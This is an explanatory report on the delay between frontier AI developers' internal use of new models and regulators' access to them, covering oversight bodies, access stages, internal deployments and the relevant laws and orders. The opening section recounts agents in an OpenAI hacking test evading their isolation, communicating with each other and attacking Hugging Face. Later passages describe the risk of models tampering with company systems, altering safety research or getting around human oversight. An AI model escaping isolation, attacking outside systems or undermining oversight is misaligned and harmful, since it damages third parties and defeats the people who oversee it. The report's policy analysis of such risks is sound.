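# The lag between the AI that frontier developers use and the AI that regulators can use

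## What the lag is and how it is measured

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, tend to use a new model internally before they offer it to anyone else. The agencies, safety institutes and auditors that check these companies get the model later, sometimes only for a few days or in a restricted form, and sometimes not at all. The lag is the time between the start of internal use and the start of this outside access. It becomes a practical problem when a frontier model shows signs of danger, because the people who have to judge those signs may have only an older model or none at all.

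Something close to this happened in July 2026. During a test of hacking skill at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) found a way to exchange messages, though the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. They did have its logs, which made up most of some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. To get through the transcripts, they relied on GPT-5.6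 Sol, which was already publicly available, and used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI.

The case is an imperfect example of the lag because OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, so its own researchers could not query it either. But METR reports that relying on GPT-5.6 Sol led to errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on Sol. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

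### The bodies that do the overseeing

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the developers that come up most often. Several kinds of organisation, with quite different purposes, check these developers or have to deal with the dangers their models create.

In the United States the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It got a third name in autumn 2026, after President Trump signed an order on 29 September that, according to the Commerce Department, replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Its job, according to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with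 developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency under the Defense Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks, power plants and other infrastructure, are mainly interested in how frontier models affect network security and in using them for defence.

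The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's model-testing body and CAISI's nearest counterpart. The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, is a regulator that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. METR and Apollo Research are private auditors that have no legal powers and see only what a developer agrees to show them. Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive their users and developers.

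### Testing access and working use

Testing access is permission to run a model to evaluate it, usually for a limited time and purpose. Working use is the ability to use the model for a regulator's own tasks, such as reading logs, finding vulnerabilities in its own network or running an investigation. News reports often call both "access", which makes the reports hard to compare.

CAISI's position in April 2026 illustrates the difference. Anthropic had just decided against a public release of Mythos Preview, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit security flaws, and had given it to around 40 selected organisations. CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability, according to a Politico story that Reuters reported in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) but could not immediately confirm. Federal agencies were also under a presidential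 directive to stop using Anthropic's products, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) dates to 27 February. FedScoop found that the International Trade Administration, which like CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, was among the agencies that had stopped using the company's technology or planned to. On the face of the directive, CAISI's staff could run Mythos Preview to measure it but could not count on any Anthropic model for their everyday work.

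METR's investigators at OpenAI were in the opposite position. They had a tool to work with but could not test the model they were investigating. The NSA was using Mythos Preview itself, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the agency, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CISA had neither kind of access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on CISA reported two days later that Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do but had not given it the model.

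A body normally needs only the developer's consent to test a model. To use the model in its work, it also needs a contract, security approval, a budget and competent staff, and a political dispute can block that use at any of these points. Each body therefore has two lags for each model, and the lag for working use will usually be longer.

### The lag as a sum of stages

For working use the lag has four parts.

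The first is internal-only use, the period when only the developer's staff have the model. Its length varies, and outsiders can seldom observe it.

The next stage is negotiating access. In mid-April 2026, agencies were asking the Office of Management and Budget whether they could use Mythos Preview, and the office said it was looking into it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House and Anthropic were discussing terms, and that two sources thought agencies might get the model within weeks.

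The next stage is procurement and security approval, in which an agency must buy the service, confirm that the supplier is safe and clear the tool for its own networks and data. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, attributes much of the US government's slowness at this stage to convoluted purchasing rules, outdated computer systems and high security needs.

The last part of the lag is the time staff need to learn the tool. Vaintrob argues that even if procurement were streamlined, agencies would have to train staff, probably hire and vet new people, and update complex and sensitive systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption has sped up since that essay appeared, though a handful of large agencies account for most of it. Gallup reports that public-sector workers still trail the leading private industries but have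 closed much of the gap. These findings cover whether officials use AI at all, not how recent their models are, so an office where everyone used a two-year-old model would count as a high adopter despite its long lag.

If every stage waits for the one before, the lag is simply their sum:

lag = internal-only use + negotiation + procurement and approval + staff learning

The lag for testing access includes only the first two terms and any time the testers need to set up. The table gives invented lengths for an imaginary agency and one new model.

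| Stage | Invented length | Overlap with other stages |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-only use | 2 months | Talks and paperwork can go on during it |
| Negotiation of access | 1 month | Can take place during internal-only use |
| Procurement and security approval | 5 months | The agency can clear the supplier and its platform in advance, though checks on the particular model may remain |
| Staff learning | 2 months | Practice on an earlier model helps, but the rest requires the new one |

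The stages take ten months if they run one after another. If negotiations instead open on the day the developer's staff get the model, and procurement starts as soon as they end, those two stages take six months, including the two months of internal-only use. Two months of learning then bring the lag to eight months. For an agency that had cleared the supplier beforehand and needed no further checks, the lag would be four months, made up of internal-only use and learning. When stages overlap, the lag is set by the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and shortening any other stage does not reduce it. In this example, cutting negotiations from a month to a week would not help the agency that had already cleared its supplier, because they would end before internal-only use did anyway.

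### From lag to capability gap

A delay in months says little about how much weaker the overseer's tool is. For that one needs the capability gap, the difference in ability between the best model a developer uses and the best model an oversight body can use on the same day. At a steady rate of progress it is a product:

capability gap = lag × rate of progress

If models gain 3 points a month on a hypothetical test, the agency with the ten-month lag works with a tool 30 points below the developer's. With the eight-month lag the gap is 24 points, and with the four-month lag it is 12. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the ten-month lag produces a gap of 60 points, even though the agency is no slower than before.

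Vaintrob warns that a fixed delay turns into a growing gap if capabilities improve faster than linearly. For example, if the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every five months, a ten-month lag always leaves the agency with a model that can complete tasks only a quarter as long as the developer's can. When the developer's model can do eight hours of work, the agency's can do two, a difference of six hours. Ten months later, the developer's can do 32 hours and the agency's eight, a difference of 24 hours. The ratio stays constant while the difference grows. Which of the two matters depends on the job, and for oversight that is still an open question.

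According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), agents at the start of the year could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. An overseer using agents from a year earlier could have relied on them only for tasks about a third as long. Vaintrob also allows that the gap might not widen, for instance if progress plateaued or if adoption became a top national priority.

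The formula simplifies in two ways. New models arrive in jumps, so the real gap on a given day may be zero or a whole generation, and the formula gives something like an average. It also assumes that everyone eventually gets the same model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run versions with fewer safeguards internally and connect them to code and infrastructure that no outside customer can reach. An outside body could therefore receive a model on the same day as the company's staff and still have a weaker tool. METR's investigators had this problem when filters against cyber misuse interfered with their analysis, until OpenAI let them use Sol without the filters.

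### Ahead of the public, behind the developer

The lag cannot fall below zero if it is measured from the day the developer's staff can use a model, but it can come close. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on terms that let any company withdraw without public disclosure.

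If the lag is measured from public release, it is negative when regulators get a model before the public does, as parts of the US government did in 2026. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. CAISI tested the model before its wide release in July, with OpenAI's technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the lifting of the restrictions. When GPT-6 Astra followed, Fortune (2026) reported that the US government was among the small group with full access to its cybersecurity capabilities.

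Getting access to models before the public does helps a government against attackers who have to use public models. It doesn't reduce the government's lag behind the developer, which is the lag that matters when the danger comes from a model inside the company. "The US government" is also too broad a unit for measuring a lag, as the case of the NSA and CISA showed in April. A usable figure has to specify the government body, the model and the kind of access.

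### Why the lag matters for warnings

People who think about AI risk often assume that dangerous abilities will grow gradually enough to give warning. A model would do something alarming on a small scale, and people would have some months to prepare before a later model could do it on a large scale. The value of the warning depends on how much time people have to act on it. Suppose a sign appears in a developer's internal model twelve months before the ability becomes dangerous. An agency with a ten-month lag would have a model as good as that one for only the last two months, while an agency with a four-month lag would have one for eight. If the sign appeared only six months ahead, the first agency would still be using a weaker model when the ability became dangerous.

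There are three objections to this reasoning. An agency can act on a warning without having the model, by asking the developer for information or telling it to stop. An older tool may be good enough for the task. And if abilities arrived in a sudden leap, there would be no advance notice to lose. But a sudden leap would hardly favour slow adoption, since only agencies that were already equipped could respond. Vaintrob therefore wants capacity in place before a crisis, and adds that agencies that rush to adopt AI during one are likely to cut corners on security and testing.

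The lag also worsens what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. An overseer who cannot examine the newest models waits longer for that data. IFP, a Washington think tank that argues for a larger CAISI budget, writes that the federal government was largely unprepared for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 after more than a year of warning about AI-driven cyberattacks. By that account, the warnings came in time, but the agencies had not built the capacity to use them.

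### What evidence exists

No developer or oversight body publishes a measurement of the lag, so anyone estimating it must work from documents written for other purposes.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model, sometimes touch on internal use. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that could block the model before internal use began, which confirms that the company treats internal use as a separate step. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development, and notes that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on models used internally. California's law SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and the EU's code of practice requires a description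 of how a model has been used, but neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments. The paper proposes a list of disclosures, from benchmark scores to the number of employees with access, but the list does not include the date on which staff began to use a model.

Kwon and Casper explain that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist or what they can do. A public release leads to user reports, press coverage and outside research, but internal use leads to none of these. Even the company may not know exactly when internal use of a system began, since developers keep adjusting internal systems, which don't need the fixed versions that customers demand.

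It is also hard to establish when regulators gain access to a model, though for different reasons. Most of what is known about government access to Mythos Preview comes from unnamed sources speaking to reporters, and Anthropic named only 12 of the roughly 40 organisations that received it. Budgets are firmer but less direct evidence. IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at about $15 million and its needs at $84 million or more, which suggests where delays are likely but not when they happen. Expert estimates fill some of the remaining gaps, but they are uncertain.

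In practice this means estimating bounds on the lag. CISA still lacked Mythos Preview weeks after the model's release, so its lag was at least that long. The true lag was longer because Anthropic's staff had been using the model before the release, but only Anthropic could say by how much.

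## Models that only the developer's staff can use

Anthropic's staff began using a first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, the date on its *System Card* (2026). Outsiders rarely learn such exact dates, and some models are never released outside the company.

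### Why companies use new models internally first

Developers spend part of the delay preparing the model for customers. Engineers train it to refuse harmful requests, build infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve it on important tasks. This takes weeks, according to *Under the Radar* (2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Staff can start using the model before any of this work is complete. They have little need for the refusals, and high running costs matter less when only employees use the model.

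Companies also test models for dangerous abilities before release. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) worry about internal models in general but approve of this testing. They add that the delay can give security firms with early access time to fix flaws before attackers get a model that can find them.

The commercial motive is harder to reconcile with outside oversight. A model that can do the work of engineers and researchers is most valuable to a developer while its rivals don't have it. In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in these companies, and that whoever automates that labour first can use the gain to pull further ahead. They therefore expect companies to cut back on outside releases, and think it likely that a growing number of advanced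 systems will only ever be used internally. Delaney and Acharya give a modest early example from Google, whose engineers use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data.

Some internal models are not meant for release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that when a stronger Anthropic model known only as "Model 2" came to light in August 2026, the company said it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

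### What staff do with them

Staff use these models mostly to write code and build the next models. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and its released counterpart, Mythos 5, heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff produced eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as the average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80% of it. Kwon and Casper note that staff can also let an internal model start training runs and direct other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions could also change the instructions that govern the model's behaviour.

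The best outside measurement of how a developer's internal use of AI affects the pace of its research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

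The number is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers cannot check the reasoning. METR's team had more access than almost any outsider gets, but still did not have unrestricted use of the unreleased models.

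Using a model inside the company creates dangers that a test before release comes too late to catch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists theft of the model, misuse by employees, and a model that pursues its own goals while working on the company's systems. Anthropic's separate risk report on Mythos Preview analyses the last of these dangers. It considers how a model could use its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

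### The record so far

The table lists the cases with usable dates. The intervals start and end at different kinds of events, so they are only loosely comparable.

| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of pretraining, around August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | In existence by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | At least 10 months |
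| o3 (OpenAI) | Announcement, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | 4 months |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | In use by 15 July 2026 | No release planned as of August 2026 | Open |

The GPT-4 and o1 histories come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The GPT-4 interval starts at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. A model needs more training after that before it is much use as an assistant, so the period of real internal use was probably shorter than seven months. o1 was OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. It existed under the name Q* by November 2023, but that is weak evidence of how good the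 early versions were or how many employees could use them.

The public knew about o3 for four months before being able to use it. The public also had to wait for an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in the world's leading school mathematics competition in 2025. Delaney and Acharya wrote that August that the model's release was still months away.

Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates, but six weeks overstates how long only Anthropic's staff could use it. In late March, Fortune (2026) found descriptions of the model in a data store that Anthropic had accidentally left open to the public. The company then confirmed that "early access customers" were already trying it, so access was limited to staff for about a month at most. Without the leak, the public would have learned of the model only in April. In its coverage of the leak, The Decoder (2026) added that OpenAI had reportedly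 finished pretraining a new model, codenamed "Spud".

Model 2 is the most recent case and the least like the others, because Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company described it in a risk report published on 14 August, which covered events up to 15 July. The model was a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview. The America First Policy Institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos, possibly the same model, finished training in late June. If a developer never releases a model, outsiders can't get access to it by waiting, and the internal-only period ends only when the staff switch to a better model.

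### How far ahead the internal models are

The America First Policy Institute estimates that the abilities of undisclosed models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the public frontier. This is plausible next to the six weeks for Mythos Preview, but the institute does not explain how it arrived at the figure. Since it could be an average across companies, a measurement on benchmarks or an informed guess, it deserves no more weight than a guess.

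Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months measures the value of inside knowledge, so it doesn't confirm the length of the lag in access to models. He imagines a crystal ball that shows him what he would otherwise learn over the next few months, and asks how far ahead it would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a frontier company. Of the three kinds of inside knowledge he considers, he thinks the most valuable is how companies train models to behave safely and how they react to signs of trouble. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second. Technical secrets about algorithms matter least in his view, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, though he would like to see a proper survey.

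The result covers only the value of information to one researcher, and Shlegeris expressly excludes the advantage of working with the newest models. He also talks to company researchers all the time and hears the industry's rumours, so an official without those contacts would presumably gain more than 2.5 months from the same job.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes from the company's August report that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, or about one month of progress at the current rate. On a test of how far a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not bother to give it a broad set of skills. Oddly, the newer Mythos 5 did worse on the research test than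 Mythos Preview. Still, Model 2's lead seems to have been largest in the work that the company most wanted done, which a regulator could not see from an index of general ability.

### Whether the gap is growing

Shlegeris thinks competition has shortened the internal period. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 for seven months when it had a large lead, but he doubts it could hold a leading model that long today. Companies now tend to release models soon after they finish training and testing them, so outsiders learn about new abilities soon after the staff do. He expects the trend to reverse if one company pulls well ahead, for instance because its models speed up its own research. A company that is sure of its lead has less reason to sell its best model, and Shlegeris worries that it would be most secretive when information mattered most.

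Delaney and Acharya put more weight on the incentive to hold models back. As models get better at research, each release gives competitors a better research tool, so this incentive grows even in a close race. The two views are compatible if a company sells its second-best model and keeps the best one. Model 2 fits that description, but one case is weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic's own explanation is that the model was only exploratory.

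The America First Policy Institute supports early access for government and network defenders, but thinks that such programmes are probably widening the gap between internal models and those available outside. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that export controls, government limits on GPT-5.6 and the paperwork that several laws require before a release all delay the public version while staff keep using the internal one. At the time of writing, Mythos had been in internal use for four months without a public release. The essay therefore recommends against delaying releases unless companies also slow development and internal use.

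The author concedes that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term and gives defenders a head start, but is far from confident about the net effect. The effect on oversight bodies depends on who is on the list, as the difference between the NSA and CISA showed in April.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is also relevant to the capability gap. If a company's internal models are two months ahead and it improves them at twice the former pace, its staff are ahead by what used to be four months of progress. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the former pace gives a lead of 2.2 to 5.8 months by the same measure. Competition may well have shortened the calendar delay since GPT-4, but an overseer could still be further behind in ability than before.

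### What the law requires

Two American states regulate internal use directly, through nearly identical provisions in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and in force from the start of 2027. The laws' main duties fall on large frontier developers, which in California are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

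Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its assessments before it releases a model or uses one "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use. It must also report serious safety incidents and say whether internal use was involved. The deadline for these reports is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in both if lives are in imminent danger.

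Kwon and Casper compared these laws with the EU's rules and a federal bill, and found three kinds of gap. One is uncertainty about what the rules cover. Neither state defines "extensively", so a company can argue about whether ten researchers or a thousand, or a week or a year, is enough. Both states also define deployment as giving a model to a third party, so the detailed public report is due only when a model leaves the company.

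It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but for general-purpose models it refers to placing them on the market. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most internal models, because staff normally use them with tools and other software attached, but nobody has tested this interpretation. The Act's exemption for scientific research probably does not apply to a company that uses a model to build its next product.

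The rules are also weak on timing, because they are written for products that stay the same between checks, and internal models seldom do. The state laws let developers set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must evaluate models over their whole life and update their reports after material changes, but here too they decide which changes are material. Many small changes can add up to a much stronger model without any one of them triggering a new assessment. The quarterly summaries are a backstop, but they are so far apart that the six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement could have fallen entirely between two of them.

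The last gap is in the information regulators receive. The states receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no procedure for verifying them. In the EU, a developer must write a detailed report on each model it places on the market. If the recital does bring internal models into the law, developers would seem to need to write one for those models too. Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect the regulator to receive mainly the developer's general safety framework, plus reports of serious incidents.

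### Why a regulator cannot ask for an unknown model

A regulator normally establishes that the law covers a company's activity, demands the relevant documents, checks them and then enforces the rules. With internal models, this procedure fails at the first step. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how staff use it, but the regulator must show that the law applies before it can compel the company to disclose them.

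Kwon and Casper use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, as an example of the problem. The bill would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model on request. But officials would have to know which developer to ask, and the penalty for refusing is a ban on releasing the model, which would not deter a company that never meant to release it. A firm could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and officials would find out only from a whistleblower or a later release. Officials may learn little even when they know a company's name. The America First Policy Institute says that the US government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, a well-known developer, because the company has never released a model.

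A regulator could order every known developer to list all the models its staff use. This would help, but the regulator would have nothing to compare the list with, and the company would decide when a retrained version counts as a new model. New York's law goes part of the way by requiring large developers to register with the state every two years, which identifies the companies but not the models they run.

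Orders about a particular model can also miss models that only the developer's staff can use. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, a leaked version of its letter named only those two models, so foreign staff who lost access to them could still have used a stronger successor. Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing that same month, focuses mainly on models that companies plan to release, though it provides for talks about models still under development.

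Insiders are the remaining source of information about these models. California protects employees who report concerns if their job is to manage the risk of serious safety incidents, while New York's law has no such protection. Whistleblowers and incident reports mostly reveal failures, so officials who rely on them don't know what normal internal use looks like and can't judge the failures against it.

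### Risk reports on internal use

The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. In February 2026 Anthropic published the first company-wide risk report under the latest version of its safety policy, and it plans a new one every three to six months. Developers will have to produce more documents of this kind. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU's code. It recommends a new report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. On a fixed schedule like Anthropic's, the next report can come months after that.

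Outside reviews give some idea of how far to trust such reports. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the February report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Much of the case rested on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. For the August report, METR saw a private version and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

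The public wording was also more reassuring than the private wording, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

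This is far more than the public knows about most internal models, but it came late. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report described.

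## Agreements and laws that give access before release

Developers can choose to show regulators a model before release, and some laws let officials demand access if they know the model exists. In the United States, federal testing before release depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but developers can sell models in Europe before the Commission evaluates them. In most cases with published dates, outside testers had the model for between three days and three weeks.

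### Voluntary agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first American agreements in August 2024, in separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that such memoranda are not legally binding. A company could therefore have waited until the night before release to share a model, or not shared it at all, without breaking the law.

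UK AISI also depends on developers' consent for access. It tested several of Anthropic's models before release in 2025 and 2026, but it has no statutory right to do so, and the US government has since asked for models to be withheld from it.

The American agreements built partly on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but they survived when President Trump rescinded it on taking office in January 2025. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had renegotiated them and had reached new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The total seems to include tests after release, so the number done before release is unknown. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure abilities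 that refusals would otherwise hide. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

Meta was not among the five companies in the announcement. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a minimum testing period, which leaves the length of each test to be settled case by case.

### Executive Order 14409

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft order under which companies could have given the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release. Trump abruptly decided not to sign it in May 2026, and the order he signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the change to David Sacks, an adviser and former White House AI czar, who also kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted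 to make it compulsory.

The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and defend computer systems, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in setting up the review.

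A developer can then ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Conditions on confidentiality, security and use apply to the government's access. The developer can decline at any of these steps, and the order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models.

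Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply with the terms. The period is counted back from the release to partners, not to the public. If partners got a model 60 days before the public, the government could get it 90 days before the public, as in the abandoned draft.

The effect of early access on the lag depends on how long staff have already been using the model. If staff use it for six weeks before release, an agency that receives it one week before release is five weeks behind them, and one that gets the full 30 days is 12 days behind. If the company does not plan to release the model, as with Anthropic's Model 2, the 30-day period never starts.

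The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model would not meet it by being able to help someone make a biological weapon or by deceiving its developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety to security. It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may gain closer cooperation with security agencies but also face more probing questions about how they built and tested their models.

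Companies may be less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how measures such as the June restrictions on Anthropic's models affect companies' compliance with the order. A developer might reasonably prefer a 30-day review to such restrictions. But this pressure affects only companies that think the government would act against them, and it gives officials no right to access a particular model at a particular time.

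The strongest criticism of the order's design is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Mingyan Liu makes this argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Several agencies do share the work of developing the benchmarks, but the director makes the final decision.

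The order covers the use of models for ordinary work separately from their review. It directs CISA to help federal agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A presidential memorandum three days later directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. Reviewing a model doesn't automatically give an agency access under either provision, so an agency could spend 30 days testing a model and then have to obtain it again for its own work.

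### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for these reviews on 1 August, the deadline, and presented it to selected companies three days later. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The order makes the benchmarks and the threshold secret but not the framework itself, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that policymakers had expected to see the details. The White House chose not to publish the framework. It did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, and Axios found in September that they were essentially working from memory.

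Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. One source told Axios that the government in effect relies on developers to know when they are building a frontier model.

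During a review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is limited. It is unclear from the report whose employees these are. If they are the developer's, the review would narrow the lag by limiting the company's own access to the model, which no other measure described here does. But the order lists insider risk among the conditions on government access, so the limit may well apply to officials.

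Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing late makes the results more relevant to the version customers will get, but the government then sees the model near the end of the period when only the developer can use it. Semafor reported before the meeting that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the framework formalised existing practice more than it extended the government's access.

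Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy favours the largest companies, which have read the rules. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria for trusted partners. Allied governments have the same problem as small developers. Axios could not establish whether any of them would qualify as partners (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

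Less is public about the tests themselves, too. Administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders can no longer tell from CAISI's publications whether it is testing models as often as before.

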